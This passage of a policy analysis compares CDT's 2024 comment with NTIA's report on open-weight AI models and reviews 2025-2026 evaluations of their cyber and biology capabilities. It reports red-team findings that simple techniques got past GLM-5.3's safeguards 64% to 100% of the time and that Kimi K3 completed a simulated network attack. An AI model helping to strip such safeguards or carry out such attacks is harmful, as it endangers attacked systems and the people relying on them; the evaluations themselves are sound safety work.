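The most important difference concerns later restrictions. NTIA kept licensing on its list without proposing any of the safeguards, such as deadlines and quick appeals, that CDT had thought a court would require. It wrote only that any restriction would need "legal and constitutional analysis", citing CDT's comment.

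NTIA took no position on whether weights are speech. In one endnote, it reported that some commenters thought so and cited Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who denies that there is a general First Amendment right to distribute weights. But in another endnote, NTIA said that a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on what it expresses. The court in *Corley* had reasoned similarly about the program for unlocking DVDs, so NTIA was describing the kind of rule most likely to survive CDT's objections.

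NTIA added a good example to CDT's case about compute thresholds. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, too few to meet the executive order's definition, but it outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B, which does meet it, on a number of benchmarks. NTIA therefore proposed considering ten factors, including a model's training data, the tasks it can perform and the number of people using it. It also noted that as small models become more capable, there is more reason for any definition to cover them, but as training becomes cheaper, so many people may be able to train them that no one could enforce the rule.

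NTIA agreed with CDT that companies using open models must obey the same civil rights laws as everyone else, but it was more worried than CDT that open models might make discrimination worse. People can fine-tune a model to remove its protections against bias, and may then use it in decisions about loans or health care with little oversight. NTIA thought more research was needed on how much open weights change this risk, whereas CDT had treated the problem as common to open and closed models.

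CDT and NTIA also described foreign competition differently. CDT had emphasised the strength of foreign open models, whereas NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made abroad. Foreign developers could therefore save money by adopting the American models, and foreign armed forces could use them. If NTIA was right, the US had a larger lead to protect through restrictions than CDT suggested. But NTIA did not claim that restrictions would work, and it thought publishing American models might also discourage other countries from relying on China's.

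NTIA adopted little of what the coalition had requested on agency review. It recommended collaboration in research and monitoring, and deference to agencies with expertise in a particular risk. It did not recommend that civil rights and competition agencies help review export controls, or that the public be able to comment on them first.

### Agreement and influence

These similarities do not show that CDT changed NTIA's mind. NTIA cited CDT's comment in 12 of its 286 endnotes and the coalition letter in three. Eight of those 12 endnotes support passages on competition, innovation, research or audits. Two concern the First Amendment, one concerns marginal risk, and one concerns the difficulty of tracking what people do with modified models. In its recommendations, NTIA cited CDT only once, on the First Amendment.

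The citation on marginal risk is especially weak evidence of influence. NTIA quoted 17 comments on that point, including ones from Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. Davidson had also endorsed the approach before the coalition sent its letter. He told Axios that the conclusion rested on a "very broad look" at views from industry, civil society and other governments.

CDT supplied NTIA with some arguments and references, most visibly on outside audits and the Constitution. But many commenters wanted roughly what CDT wanted, and NTIA might well have reached the same recommendations without CDT. Showing that CDT had a larger influence would require an earlier draft of the report or an account from someone who worked on it.

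### Other reactions

Other advocates of openness were also pleased. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the advice against any current restrictions. Jenn Taylor Hodges, who ran Mozilla's US public policy work, went further than Bankston did in his quoted remarks, telling MeriTalk that the government should put more resources into open-source AI as a counterweight to the largest technology companies.

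In *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi, policy director at New America's Open Technology Institute, praised the breadth of NTIA's analysis. He emphasised the benefits of open models to public safety and American foreign policy as well as to competition and research. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, said that many supposed justifications for restrictions lacked concrete support. In September, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union also expressed approval in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024).

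This praise is better evidence of the report's politics than of its accuracy. Mozilla had already drafted the coalition letter with CDT, the Open Technology Institute had signed it, and Public Knowledge had urged NTIA to protect open models. The comments filed before the report are a better guide to critics' likely objections on either side.

Databricks, a software company that publishes open models, had told NTIA that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks and that developers should be free to release even the most advanced ones. By that standard, NTIA was too ready to regulate, because it kept licensing and bans as options without showing they were needed. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring could burden small companies, expose confidential information and waste public money if the government did it badly.

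Anthony Barrett, another commenter, wanted more caution than NTIA later recommended. He argued that developers should first offer a model through controlled access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient period. NTIA discussed making such staged releases compulsory but did not recommend it. Barrett's objection is the harder one to answer, because NTIA conceded that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after the weights were public. A trial period would let some of that evidence emerge while the developer could still withdraw the model. It would also delay every harmless release, and most releases were harmless on the evidence available in July 2024.

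## The monitoring plan and CDT's position, 2025 to 2026

The federal government has built part of the monitoring programme that NTIA recommended. The executive order behind NTIA's report was revoked in January 2025, but federal staff have since tested open-weight models from at least three companies and published the results.

### Export rules and the AI Action Plan

In its final week, in January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls, which the coalition had worried about in March 2024. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted weights that anyone can download. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

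The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more supportive of open weights than NTIA had been. The administration hoped American open models would become global standards, let developers choose between open and closed release, and assigned NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a commentary by a researcher who co-wrote a submission to the White House, calls the plan's passages on open models limited.

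Monitoring remained in the plan as a national security task. According to MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*, the administration assigned evaluation of the most powerful systems to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the former AI Safety Institute under that name in June 2025. NIST, the center's parent agency, has since begun calling it CAISSI.

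### What the government tests, and what it leaves out

CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025, then Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the last jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST has looked for contractors to host open-weight models for CAISI, so the work seems likely to continue.

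This covers much of the first step NTIA described, collecting evidence, and some of the second, since CAISI estimates how far the models trail closed ones. But CAISI's published findings don't include a threshold at which officials would act or a list of responses. Other governments have not supplied these either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open release in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how a developer should publish an advanced model.

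All the models in these evaluations came from Chinese companies. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". That framing suggests that CAISI chose its subjects partly for reasons of competition, though it does not make the measurements wrong. Officials can learn little from the results about what an American developer might publish next.

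The White House has a separate, voluntary programme for American models, which resulted from an order Trump signed in June 2026. The order lets the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. Three people familiar with the programme told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026) that an exempt model might still face review after a jump in capability.

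Starting with closed models is defensible, because they are more capable and NTIA wanted to use them as an early warning. But NTIA had also asked the government to decide which models it should test before their developers publish the weights. Missing a danger in those models matters more, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

### CDT after July 2024

Kevin Bankston discussed NTIA's recommendations on The Road to Accountable AI, a podcast whose host, Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, had signed the coalition letter. Bankston cited the same three benefits as CDT's March comment, but was more guarded than in his July statement. He said that open source would not always be a silver bullet for competition and that the weakness of existing safeguards was worrying. He also asked listeners to attribute his remarks on the First Amendment to him as a scholar and not necessarily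 to CDT.

CDT returned to the subject on 14 March 2025, in its comment on the forthcoming AI Action Plan. CDT (2025) asked the administration to promote "an open AI ecosystem" and to invest in the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing power and data. The Open Source Initiative reproduced a summary of CDT's recommendation that reads "Preserve and promote open model development". CDT also asked that NIST keep developing tests and voluntary standards, and that these cover present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy as well as the risks of chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

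CDT continued to support both open models and better measurement of their risks, as it had in 2024, under an administration with very different priorities. Later CDT statements on open weights are hard to find, and it is unclear whether the models of 2026 have changed its view.

### How far behind, and made where

In 2024, commenters gave NTIA estimates of the gap between closed and open models, ranging from about eight months to a year and a half. Government institutes and independent researchers have since measured the gap.

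The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. It then looked for the earlier closed model that had performed about as well as each open-weight model. CAISI made similar comparisons across several subjects in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, summarised in Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, used an index of cyber capability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

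| Open-weight model | Subject | Months behind closed models | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several subjects | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several subjects | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The table shows that officials have roughly half a year between seeing a capability in a closed model and seeing it in one that anyone can download, which is very little time to agree on a threshold, let alone pass a law. Because the evaluators used different tests, the table does not show whether the gap is still shrinking. AISI also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

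CDT was right to emphasise foreign developers. NTIA had written in 2024 that many American open models were ahead of most closed models made abroad. By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, and American and British companies relied on them. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. This figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a blog post and the firm invests in such companies.

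### Cyberattacks

In 2024, CDT relied on a report from Microsoft and OpenAI that hackers had made modest gains from using AI. Models have improved greatly since that report, but much of the new evidence is about AI capabilities in general, and the leading closed models still perform better than the open ones.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, while it was available only through Moonshot's own service. Their main exercise was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which begins with the attacker already inside and takes 32 steps. A human expert would need around 20 hours. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institutes reported these results:

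| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. In a second test, which used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

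Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reported.

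None of these scores measures marginal risk directly. If attackers could use the best closed models freely, a weaker open model would add little. But the institutes tested the American closed models after switching off their safeguards, and ordinary customers cannot switch them off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. AISI's researchers likewise found that safeguards hardly impeded their tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

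In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but that defenders could also benefit. Anthropic sells closed models and was comparing a competitor's product with its own, so its numbers need outside confirmation. Whatever the exact numbers, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are, as NIST (2026) noted about GLM-5.2.

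Later developments have weakened CDT's 2024 reading most clearly on this point. CDT had doubted that removable safeguards distinguished open models from closed ones. That doubt was reasonable when neither kind of model could help a skilled hacker much, but it is harder to defend now that the capabilities are dangerous and only the developer of a closed model can cut off a user who misuses it.

The evidence still comes from simulations. The practice network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its designers had built in. The tests cannot show how many real attacks open-weight models have caused, or how many they have helped to prevent.

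### Biological weapons

The newer evidence on biology is worrying but less informative about open release. The British AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. That weakens CDT's 2024 conclusion that models offered essentially what a person could find on the internet. AISI also put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so open models may soon have the abilities that closed models have today.

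CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. This suggests a marginal risk, meaning a risk that open weights add, but neither refusal counts nor high scores on laboratory questions show whether the model's answers would help anyone make a weapon. Establishing that risk would take a trial like those RAND and OpenAI ran in early 2024, but larger and with an extra group using a closed model with its safeguards on.

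NIST is drafting practices for evaluating "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what people can do, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. CDT argued that an attacker would still need materials and equipment. That remains true, but a model that can troubleshoot experiments may reduce the need for practical expertise.

### Whether the threshold has been reached

NTIA never specified how much marginal risk would justify intervening. By July 2026, parts of the administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

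The main argument that the threshold has been reached concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. An open release of a similarly capable model ends that head start for all defenders at once. AISI described the risk from publishing models with strong cyber capabilities as persistent and irreversible, and by its figures defenders have only a few months to prepare.

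On the other side, 77 organisations signed a letter on 24 July 2026 opposing "premature restrictions", as quoted in Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026). CDT had used much the same word in 2024. The signatories, many of which have a commercial interest in open models, argued that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem, not on one leading model (Microsoft, 2026). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open systems are not inherently less secure, and that domestic rules penalising them would let other countries take the lead.

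The US government cannot license what Z.ai publishes in China, which is a harder problem for advocates of restriction. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's statement on open weights that protectionist bans would not address his most serious security concerns. Under NTIA's test, a new American open model that is weaker than GLM-5.3 adds little risk, because GLM-5.3 is already available.

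The evidence now justifies some action on cyber risk, including testing powerful American open-weight models before release. Exempting them from voluntary review is hard to defend, particularly because voluntary review would avoid most of the constitutional problems CDT foresaw with compulsory review. The case for banning publication is much weaker while the strongest open models come from abroad, but it would become stronger if an American developer were about to publish weights for a model well ahead of any already in circulation. Any licensing system would then face the question CDT raised in 2024 of whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this still unclear but recommends building First Amendment protections into such a system.
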